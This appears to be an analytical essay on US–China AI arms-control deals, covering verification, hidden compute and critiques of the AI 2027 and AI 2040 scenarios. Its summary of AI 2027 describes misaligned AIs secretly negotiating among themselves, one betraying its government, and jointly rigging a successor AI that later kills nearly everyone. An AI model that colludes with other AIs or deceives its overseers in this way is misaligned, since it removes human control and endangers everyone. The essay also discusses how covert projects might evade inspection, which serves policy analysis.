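In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification can work even if it is far from perfect, since inspectors would need to give each country only a little confidence that the other is holding back.

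The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a country would need better than even odds that the other was holding back before it would do the same. If it were worth 11, a country would do better to race even if it were certain the other was holding back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because a race could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning country. Those are good reasons for a low value, but someone who expects to control the AI and dominate the world would choose a higher one.

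Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad loss of control would have to be for a pause to hold. On their scale, a safe win is worth 1, and losing to the rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Racing carries a 15% risk of loss of control. For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, their formulas imply that each will pause alongside the other if loss of control is worth about −1.6 or less. For each to pause even if the other raced, it would have to be worth about −8.9 or less. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to pause. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, a mutual pause can hold when loss of control is worth −0.8.

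In the model, a country that is very far behind is more likely to cheat than the leader. Cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking, so it would pause alongside the leader only if it valued loss of control at about −4.2 or lower. The leader would pause much more readily because it expects to win if both countries proceed carefully.

### The price of inspections

Inspections reduce suspicion, and they lower s because inspectors may find the hidden project. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude that if inspections had no side effects, two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

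If inspectors could detect any violation at once, a country that cheated would be no better off than one that armed openly with no agreement in place, because the other side would take just as long to respond in either case. Since the agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race, both would prefer to keep it.

This can be reconciled with the finding that a huge prize makes almost any project worth trying, because that finding holds C at 50, while Coe and Vaynman let the parties change the terms until complying is attractive enough. A country that would probably win an open race gets a more generous deal in return for not racing. That works for a dispute over a province. For a decisive lead in AI, compensating a country for giving up an 80% chance of dominance could take close to 80% of everything the two sides have to divide. If the other side had to hand over this share in instalments,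 it might also stop partway. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that if a lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has little incentive to join even a system that only warns each side of the other's progress.

In practice, inspections do have side effects. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both requirements.

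Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries therefore could not be sure that it had disarmed, and their doubts contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

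In the simple model, inspections can make cheating more attractive even when they make it less likely to succeed. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of success and cheats only if that chance exceeds a threshold of 40%, so it complies. New inspections halve its chance of success to 15%, but they also reveal where its air defences are weak, which cuts the value of complying from 50 to 35. The threshold falls to 10%, and cheating is now the better choice. The government might also expel the inspectors.

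Researchers disagree about how severe this problem is for AI. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be mild because the data centres for superintelligence would be hard to hide and countries could keep military AI in other buildings. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about AI in general. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are deeply mixed and often identical.

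Daley puts large AI data centres somewhere in between. They are as visible as other heavy industry, but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who checks whether a training run is under the limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips. Better technology does not clearly solve this, because AI that can find violations in the monitoring data can also extract secrets from it, even years after it was collected. Daley therefore wants monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, and says nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

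Knowing how capable a rival is can also be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn each other's capabilities, because both cut corners when they know the race is close. The teams have no agreement, so the result applies most directly to what would happen if an agreement broke down. It is still a reason for inspectors to count chips and avoid examining research results.

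### Does shared fear remove the incentive to cheat?

Some people who favour an agreement think covert projects are a smaller danger than these models suggest. They argue that only governments truly afraid of AI would sign such a demanding deal, and that governments that afraid would not want to build it in secret. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support, as it suggests that adding accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

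The opposing view is that fear changes where the parties set the limit but doesn't remove the incentive to exceed it. Suppose an AI slightly above the limit would bring each of two countries better medicine and other shared benefits worth 6, but also a risk that costs each of them 10. The country that built it would also gain an advantage worth 8 at the other's expense. That advantage cancels out when the two countries' results are added, so together they would gain 12 and lose 20, and they agree to ban the AI. But a country that builds it alone gains 14 and loses 10, which leaves it 4 better off.

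Suppose both governments become twice as afraid. The risk from this AI then subtracts 20 from each one's payoff, so neither would build it, even in secret. But they would also have negotiated a lower cap, where the risk again subtracts 10, and an AI just above that cap would be as tempting as this one was before.

This argument is sound for small violations. It is weaker for a project that aims at a decisive advantage, because an edge worth 8 would not let a government conquer its rivals. To gain a decisive advantage, a government would have to go far beyond the cap and build the kind of system that frightened it into signing. Fear of such a system could deter a dash for superintelligence while doing little to prevent a series of minor breaches.

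The two are hard to separate if AI speeds up AI research. A hidden system slightly better than the permitted ones could help build a better one, and leaders who approved only the first step might find the second easier to approve. There may also be systems strong enough to disable an enemy's networks but not dangerous enough to frighten their makers, so fear of misalignment would not deter anyone from building them.

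Fear of losing control also has to be strong on both sides. If winning is worth 1,000 and catastrophe −1,000, cheating is never worthwhile for a government that sees at least a 47.5% chance of losing control. For a government that sees a 40% chance, cheating is worthwhile if the project has more than about a 12% chance of success. For one that sees a 10% chance, the project needs only a chance above 2.6%. Two governments could sign the same warning about AI and still differ this much in their estimates. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and new government safety institutes as signs that concern about losing control has grown since 2023. Most of that evidence shows that people consider the risk serious, but it falls well short of showing that leaders in Washington and Beijing put it near 50%.

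Fear could also fade because the agreement works. A slowdown gives researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, and each advance lowers m. If they lowered m from 50% to 10%, a secret project that had never been worth trying would become worth trying at a 3% chance of success. National honour or fear of disgrace might make a government keep its word anyway. Otherwise, inspectors would have to get better at finding hidden projects about as fast as researchers made superintelligence safer to build.

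## The agreements depicted in AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, both from the AI Futures Project, depict deals between the United States and China at different points in the AI race. In *AI 2027*, the deal comes in July 2028, when both countries already have superintelligence and know roughly who is ahead. In *AI 2040*, it comes in 2029, before either country has superintelligence, so a country that cheated successfully could still gain a decisive lead.

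### A treaty negotiated by two AIs

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American company shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds from an older system. By the spring of 2028 it has Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its developers intended. China's DeepCent-2 is weaker and runs on fewer chips. It is also misaligned, because its developers were behind and felt they couldn't stop to fix it. Both countries are producing new weapons. Safer-4 predicts that America would probably win a war, but that much of the world's population might die.

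Both governments have reason to sign, since America would avoid a terrible war and China would avoid one it would probably lose. Their diplomats hold a summit, but the two AIs have already settled the terms in private, dividing the gains according to their relative power. DeepCent-2 bargains for itself, agreeing to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in distant space. The AIs can't yet enforce this bargain, so they start with what AI 2027 calls a decoy treaty, which prevents war without requiring either side to disarm soon.

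The two countries later enforce the treaty through hardware. Both make chips that reveal tampering and can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. They replace their old chips with these in matched steps, starting with the most important, so that neither gains by reneging. Sensors monitor the supply chain for secret attempts to make unrestricted chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the countries need to replace only a supermajority of their chips for this to work.

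The steps have to match so that neither country gains much by stopping early. Suppose, hypothetically, that America has 80 million old chips and China has 20 million, and in each of ten rounds America replaces 8 million and China 2 million. If China stops cooperating in the sixth round, America has 32 million old chips left and China has 10 million instead of 8 million. America then stops too, and the balance has barely changed. The order of replacement also matters, because a country that began with its least useful chips could complete nine rounds and still have the machines that run its best AI.

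The last round looks more dangerous because if America replaces its final 8 million chips and China keeps its final 2 million, China is the only country with unrestricted AI. But the AIs on those 2 million chips would have to defeat the AIs on the other 98 million, which now uphold the treaty. This is a good reason to think a supermajority is enough, as long as power depends mostly on the number of chips. The reasoning would fail if someone found an algorithm so much better that 2 million chips could beat 98 million.

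### A stable deal or the end of a race?

This arrangement solves the commitment problem because the chips stop the stronger country from cutting the weaker one's share later. Even a much weaker party can accept a small share, because it can count on keeping it.

But this solution depends on superintelligent AIs to design the chips, run the monitoring and negotiate the terms, so governments can't use it while the race is still undecided. The slowdown talks of December 2027 could rely only on human-made enforcement, and they failed.

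The Chinese government is also hardly a party to the real bargain. To break the treaty in 2029, it would have had to rely on DeepCent-2, which had already betrayed it. In 2030, protesters in China demand democracy. The government tries to suppress them, but its AI sabotages the attempts. A bloodless coup follows, helped by drones, and then elections.

The deal is therefore much more like a settlement reached after one side has won the race than a stable agreement between rivals. America's lead was large enough to get it most of what it wanted, but not large enough to avoid serious losses in a war. The settlement lasts because the one government with a strong motive to break it has lost control of the means to do so.

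The race ending also has a treaty. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, propose that the two countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would enforce the peace. Each government checks that the other has not rigged the design. Neither realises that the AIs have rigged it against both governments, and Consensus-1 later kills nearly everyone.

This doesn't make *AI 2027* a worse forecast, but it offers little evidence that two governments could keep an agreement while each still hoped to win. *AI 2040* has to show that they could.

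### How AI 2040 keeps the two countries level

Cotra describes the plan in *AI 2040* as, at its simplest, an arms control deal (*Total research transparency would be nice*, Planned Obsolescence). The two countries regulate advanced AI jointly so that each can take time on safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

They begin with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that each government would order its companies to supply only licensed buyers and would let the other's auditors watch. Both would also declare the chips they already have, and investigators would trace the smaller batches through the sales records of Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

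Next, the two countries move almost all of these chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Monitoring equipment there shows whether anyone is training a forbidden AI. He expects this equipment to take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

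In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies have to publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, though what customers do with AI stays private. Publication makes dangerous practices easier to spot, and it also reveals the leader's secrets. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best.

Companies that are behind can catch up because the leader has to wait. The United States and China set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it at the same time. Suppose American companies reach the ceiling in 2029 and Chinese companies are eight months behind. The American companies aren't allowed to go further, so the Chinese companies read the published methods and catch up. When the ceiling rises, both start from the same place. Companies in both countries keep competing for customers, and everyone in the world can use the resulting AIs.

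In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. They use huge numbers of these AIs to work out how to align more powerful ones. Around 2040, when they are confident in the results, they give aligned AIs control over nuclear weapons and a few other things that could be used to break the peace, while human governments keep making ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows this handover.

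Parity is meant to keep both countries in the agreement. A government that broke out would start from about the same point as its rival, and the rival could disable that government's newest data centres. The government would also give up the excellent AI and very fast economic growth that the agreement already provides.

But equal AI doesn't guarantee equal power. Alexander imagines two economies that start at the same size, with America's growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years America's would be about nine times as large, and America could overpower China without breaking any limit on AI. The scenario therefore caps growth at one doubling a year and confines AI-driven industry to zones that all parties monitor. Each added limit blocks a way of getting ahead, but it also gives the two governments another term to dispute.

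The agreement also can't last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Alexander thinks the parties would have to trust each other once a university-sized computer could train a dangerous AI, since anyone might be hiding one. He wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. The deal becomes more difficult towards the end of that period, because a cheat who would have had a long way to go to superintelligence in 2030 might need only one more step by 2038, when both countries have had AI as good as the best human experts for years.

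### What parity costs the leader

Parity is a good offer for the country that is behind but much less attractive to the country that is ahead, and Dave Friedman thinks the plan fails for this reason. His *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms that would attract Beijing, access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are also the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

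A simple calculation shows how much an agreement depends on the fear of losing control of AI. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if the AI escapes. If the AI stays under control, America has an 80% chance of winning. An agreement would divide the 100 between the two countries, and each would sign only if its share were larger than its expected payoff from racing.

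| Chance of losing control in a race | Smallest share America would accept | Smallest share China would accept | Would both accept 50–50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 18 | No |
| 30% | 56 | 14 | No |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | Yes |

China accepts an equal split in every row. America accepts one only if it puts the chance of losing control above 37.5%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions he thinks loss of control is more likely than not, so by his estimate an equal split is a good deal for America. An American president who puts the risk at 10% would expect the same split to give the country nearly a third less than racing would.

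An unequal split of 80 for America and 20 for China would leave both better off than racing at any risk above zero, but a decisive lead is hard to divide. If America keeps a large enough lead to claim 80, it may also be able to take the other 20 whenever it likes, and China has to expect that. *AI 2027* avoids this problem with chips that enforce an unequal bargain. Without such chips, parity is the split that both sides could most easily defend, but it also requires the leader to give up the most.

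Kokotajlo's other arguments are also aimed mainly at Americans. He told Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons almost never endanger the country that owns them, and that no president could use them to become dictator at home. Superintelligence, however, could turn on its owners or help a few of them take over the country. For Americans who fear this, a national victory might be worth much less than 100. If they valued it at 60, America would accept parity even if it saw no risk of losing control.

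He has also changed his mind about who should move first, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. Acting first would avoid a negotiation in which neither side wants to go first, but if he is wrong about China's dependence, America would lose part of its lead before getting anything in return.

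Some of the people who warn most loudly about AI reject parity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of governments like China's, which could use powerful AI for repression on a new scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the American lead, but many people in Washington who have no such interest would agree. For them the loser's payoff is well below 0, which makes an equal split with Beijing worse than it looks in the table.

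Even a willing president might be unable to deliver the deal. Friedman points out that companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply and would want something in exchange. He also notes that the AI Futures Project admits much of the core work on verification has not started or is not on track, although verification is ready in about three years in the scenario.

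The AI Futures Project does not expect its plan to happen. Its members put the odds of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while Friedman cites a range of 3–15%. Friedman also cites the project's estimate that an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, a high risk for an agreement that has to last from 2029 to 2040.

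### Would China want it?

Friedman and the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn both doubt the AI Futures Project's account of why China would sign, but for different reasons. 1a3orn doubts that China will fall far behind, or that its leaders would notice in time if it did. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still refuse. They might prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI from an international group that exposes their research, limits their military and weakens the Communist Party.

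Kokotajlo conceded in a reply to 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that America would have more. In the model above, if America's chance of winning fell from 80% to 60%, America would accept parity whenever the risk of losing control exceeded about 17%. China, with a 40% chance, would still accept parity at any level of risk. Parity is therefore easiest to agree on when the race is close and both governments know it.

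This reply doesn't answer Friedman, because in the model China loses nothing from inspections. If exposure to foreign auditors reduced the Party's payoff by 35 on the same scale, an equal split would be worth only 15 to it. The Party would then prefer to race from behind unless it thought the risk of losing control was above 25%. Party leaders who value secrecy that highly and think their engineers can control AI would not sign. The AI Futures Project expects the Party to change its mind as AI becomes more powerful. That is plausible, but more powerful AI would also make the Party's military secrets more valuable.

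### No agreed way to settle arguments

1a3orn's main complaint is that *AI 2040* describes in detail how governments would see each other's computers and could destroy them, but has almost nothing on how they would decide what those computers may do.

In one 2031 episode, a Chinese company gets promising results with an AI that keeps learning while people use it. This would be extremely valuable, but it would undermine safety checks, because they test a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. More generally, countries end up banning whatever most of them think is unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

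1a3orn objects that agreements are usually meant to replace contests of this kind. The World Trade Organization has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't always get its way. A government about to make its economy vulnerable to a rival would want to know what happens between the first disagreement and the destruction of its data centres. 1a3orn also doubts that anyone could devise such a procedure for an AI agreement, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Two parties can't settle a dispute by majority vote, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

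Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. Even without one, he thinks public research and mutual vulnerability would be much better than the present situation. He told Rodriguez and Cox that he imagines something more like the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than a treaty. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, working out problems as they came up, even while the two countries spied on each other.

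That alliance worked without much trust, but its members were fighting an enemy with an army in the field, and the alliance fell apart soon after that enemy surrendered. Misaligned AI is a less obvious threat, and the two countries would often disagree about how near it was. The comparison therefore fits the first year of an agreement, when both countries are frightened, better than the eighth.

Missing procedures matter for breakout because small disputes can loosen the limits without anyone deciding to cheat. In a short counter-scenario that a commenter posted on the AI Futures Project's launch thread, an Indian company publishes a paper on a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the dataset also makes the AI smarter and that the paper omits important details. The American regulator has only 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias, persuasion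 and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Months later, new tests suggest that the method may make AI more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a disputed test score.

The commenter doubts that regulation of this sort would slow algorithms by more than a factor of two, and expects the countries most willing to bend the rules to come out ahead. The story is speculative, but at least as believable as the phone call with Xi. The AI Futures Project had hoped that compulsory publication would itself slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can read about. But researchers like to publish, and a company that is first to use an idea can profit even if others copy it later. Another participant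 in the thread reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had since agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

### Other imagined futures

The same commenter prefers a different deal, in which the two countries destroy many of their chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. The commenter estimates that rebuilding would take 10–20 years if the agreement broke down, and negotiators could use that time to revive it. A hidden project might still build a smarter AI than anyone else's. But with few robots and little compute in the world, the project would have to build factories to turn its AI into power, and its rivals would notice and bomb them.

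This deal needs a much weaker assumption about restraint than *AI 2040* does, because it makes a small lead slow to exploit. The AI Futures Project replied that the proposal might be as good as its own plan or better. Its concern was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage if everyone else had advanced AI, but possibly a large one if nobody else did.

Other scenario writers avoid tying the whole story to a decisive lead. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. Their storylines proceed year by year, have several possible endings, and show how assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different policy problems. A government that cheated on an agreement during an AI winter would gain a somewhat better product, while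 the same violation during an intelligence explosion might gain it a decisive lead. An agreement's survival in an AI winter would therefore be very weak evidence that it could survive an intelligence explosion, and the deals in *AI 2040* and *AI 2027* would be harder to sustain than most.

### Where the real talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The talks achieved little, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted America to lift its export controls on chips.

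Chips remain the obvious thing for America to offer, and a "chips for safety" deal that would ease the controls is under discussion. But America has moved both to loosen and to tighten its restrictions. After Donald Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had announced sales of certain chips to China, as researchers at Fudan University recount. Around the same time, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to further restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. America cannot bargain for an agreement with chips that it sells to China anyway.

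By September, fear of an AI catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Prompt Guy's newsletter post *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (2026) reports that this notification system would be part of a new US–China AI dialogue, and that Bessent expected the two sides to meet again in about two months.

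A notification system could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't count chips, open data centres to inspectors or limit what anyone may train. Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that China would catch up, which is what *AI 2040* proposes that America allow. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

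Americans also disagree about what China wants. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes a common argument in the industry that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who made this argument admitted they were not experts on China, so he interviewed a dozen people who were.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. By making refusal worse for China, the threat might lead it to sign terms it would otherwise reject. It could also strengthen China's wish to escape those terms later, and the United States would have to keep the threat credible for as long as the agreement lasted.

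## The secret side project: its likely size, speed and chance of discovery

A government that dislikes an AI agreement can sign it anyway and hide some of its chips. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China does this. Brendan Halstead, one of the scenario's six authors, led the modelling of such projects (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). *AI 2040* concludes that a hidden project would have too few chips to reach superintelligence quickly, and that the other side would probably find it during the years it needed.

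### How many chips a country could hide

Published figures for hidden chips range from 0.1% to 1.5% of the world's AI compute, partly because they measure different things. Some cover the chips investigators would fail to trace for any reason, and others cover the chips a determined government could divert.

In Hamamoto's scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, declare their chips first. Within a year the search covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100e. Investigators cannot trace the chips from about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners have retired the chips. They find half of these chips in data centres identified from satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest. By the end of the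 first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure of about 99% for the share of AI compute in data centres large enough to declare. Alexander's own essay gives a slightly lower figure, 98.5%. The numbers may come from different versions of the scenario, which the AI Futures Project has kept correcting since July.

The authors separately estimated how much compute China could get by deliberately cheating, and a commenter quoted the estimate in the launch discussion. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments were competent, they are 80% confident that it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The commenter gave the authors' median as 1.5 million H100e. The story's branch uses about 500,000,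 in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research and development.

| Estimate | H100e | Share of 200 million | How many times smaller than the 100 million used for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| The story's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 |
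| Alexander's untraced chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 33 |

Alexander's 1.5% is therefore close to the worst case in the authors' interval. The branch has only a third of the median amount. One author explained that the median doesn't yet allow for detection, and a project that must stay secret for a decade has good reason to take fewer chips than it could.

The word "unambiguous" matters a lot in that estimate. If 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of the world's compute, the world has about 280 million H100e by the time the search ends. The 0.5% still missing is then about 1.4 million, almost as many as in the median covert project. An American official who learned of the shortfall could not tell whether the missing chips were in a scrapyard, a smuggler's warehouse or a secret laboratory.

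Chip smuggling gives some idea of how hard the tracing would be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and is more than the whole hidden project in the story. By 2029 those chips will be old, and inspectors with access to Chinese data centres should do better than researchers who work from indictments and news reports. But the estimate for this one country spans 1.3 million H100e, and inspectors under the agreement would need to be more accurate than that.

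Sales records help less when the buyer is a middleman. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and that it is also suspected of smuggling chips into China. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The remotely accessed chips are a smaller problem for an agreement because they are in foreign data centres that inspectors could visit.

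### Why a year of work might take more than ten

A reader of the launch post was baffled by the covert branch, in which the hidden project seemed to reach superintelligence around 2044, and to match top human experts only a year earlier. Without a deal, the same scenario reaches superintelligence in 2031. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, so the hidden project needs well over ten years to do about one year's work.

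One reply is that compute is a key driver of AI progress and the hidden project has very little. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents, 1/200 of the about 100 million that the world uses for AI research.

In Cotra's square-root model, a hidden project with as much research labour as the open companies but 1/200 of their compute would progress about 14 times more slowly, rather than 200 times, and one year's work would take until about 2044.

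The match with the story's date is partly luck, because the AI Futures Project uses a much more detailed model and the result changes a lot with the assumptions. At the median of 1.5 million H100e, the same calculation gives about eight years, so the project would finish in 2038. The result also depends on whose compute the project is compared with, because the world's 100 million research chips belong to rival companies that repeat much of each other's work. In another reply, a co-author estimated that a competent hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the project would take about 5.5 years and reach superintelligence in 2035.

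But the hidden project is unlikely to have as much labour as the open companies had, because near the end of a race AIs do most of the research, and they run on the same scarce chips. If the project has a thirtieth of the open companies' labour and experiment compute, it needs 30 years to make one year of their progress. It also can't match their largest training runs, a limit this formula leaves out.

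Alexander's estimate of "somewhere north of a decade" in *Introducing Plan A* lies between 5.5 and 30 years. It is a reasonable middle guess, but a government considering a secret project would hear from engineers who believed the figure was 5.5 years.

The estimate also assumes an early agreement, which in the scenario starts a year before AI can do all of a leading company's coding. One co-author wrote that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts deep into the intelligence explosion. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are right, a deal signed in 2029 would leave both countries with AIs that could already do the research. A hidden project that kept a copy might be only a few months of full-speed work from superintelligence. If it needed four months, then at a thirtieth of that speed it would finish in ten years instead of thirty.

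### Finding the project

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides the methods for finding a hidden project into unilateral ones, which a country can use without its rival's help, and bilateral ones, which need the rival's cooperation. Satellites, spies and purchase records are mostly unilateral, while inspectors and monitoring devices are mostly bilateral.

A secret project with 500,000 H100e would draw about 400 megawatts if it used as much power per H100e as the leading company's data centres in *AI 2027*. One with 1.5 million would draw 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chips from 2029 would need less power for the same work, but the data centre would still need cooling, maintenance and many staff who know its purpose.

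Most verification plans nevertheless put more effort into following chips from the factory than into searching for buildings. Few factories make advanced chips, whereas there may be no single giant building to find, because researchers are getting better at training one AI across several sites. Tracking works best for chips made after the agreement begins and worst for those already sold, which is why the year before the deal matters so much in the estimate.

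Inspectors also have to watch the data centres they know about, a separate technical problem that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses. A "prover", who runs a computing cluster, has to show a "verifier" that nobody ran undeclared work on it. The verifier checks that the prover could not have tampered with the evidence and that the prover's claims fit it. A government could pass this test at every declared site and still have a secret one.

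Harack thinks inspectors could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if governments made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments in special monitoring devices. This supports the AI Futures Project's plan for the declared 99%, but is weaker evidence that anyone would find the undeclared 1%.

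Auditors inside companies could help. Since the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project has worked on domestic measures, and it published tentative proposals for regulation in August 2026. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote the scenario, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing work, including the chip time each job used. Auditors would then check what share went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one.

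Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. That is accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but for a company with 10 million H100e, 6% is 600,000 H100e, which is more than the entire hidden project in the story.

An agreement between the two countries would add foreign inspectors and monitoring devices to these logs, so the error should be smaller. Unless it is much smaller, forbidden research inside declared data centres could outgrow anything in a secret one. Auditors inside companies also have no access to a site that only the army knows about, but they could still notice missing chips or the departure of a whole research team. Either might help an intelligence service find the site.

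The scenario predicts that detection will improve. The reply to the baffled reader says that by 2040 in the story, everyone is very confident that no covert project exists, because of technology such as lie detectors and AI auditors that can check private records without revealing them. It says the other side would very likely discover a project of that size even without this technology, but expresses less confidence in this.

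Reliable lie detectors would change arms control enormously because inspectors could simply question officials, but nobody has them yet. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog was also sceptical about detecting dishonesty from inside an AI system. The commenter cited Anthropic research from July 2026, which found that the reportable part of a model accounts for less than a tenth of its activity and that researchers could steer that part. An auditor who relied on it could miss a lot.

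### A 10% chance of success

A covert project succeeds only if it stays secret and progresses fast enough. A passage from the scenario that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog puts the chance of both below 10%. In a reply elsewhere, one of the scenario's authors put the chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The two figures are consistent because reaching expert-level AI is easier than winning.

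These estimates are best guesses. The AI Futures Project says that covert projects need more research, and that its members had different intuitions about them while writing and remain substantially uncertain.

A secret project is more likely to stay hidden if it finishes sooner. If the other side has a 10% chance of finding it each year, a project that needs 14 years has a 23% chance of staying hidden throughout, and one that needs six years has a 53% chance. A government might try to save time by hiding more chips, but a larger project is easier to find. If using 1.5 million H100e cut the work from 14 years to eight but doubled the annual risk of discovery to 20%, the chance of staying hidden would fall from 23% to 17%.

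The larger project would at least finish before 2040, unlike the smaller one. So the most dangerous size is probably in between, large enough to finish while the agreement lasts and small enough to have a fair chance of staying undetected until it finishes. The story's 500,000 H100e may be too few, in which case the branch makes cheating look less promising than it is.

The passage then says that a covert project "would not be worth taking in the first place". That doesn't follow from the 10% alone. In the simple model of cheating, 10% is well below the starting threshold of 40%, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But 10% is well above the 2.6% threshold for a decisive prize, so in that case cheating is worthwhile unless leaders are also very afraid of losing control of the AI.

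### Public algorithms and the cheater

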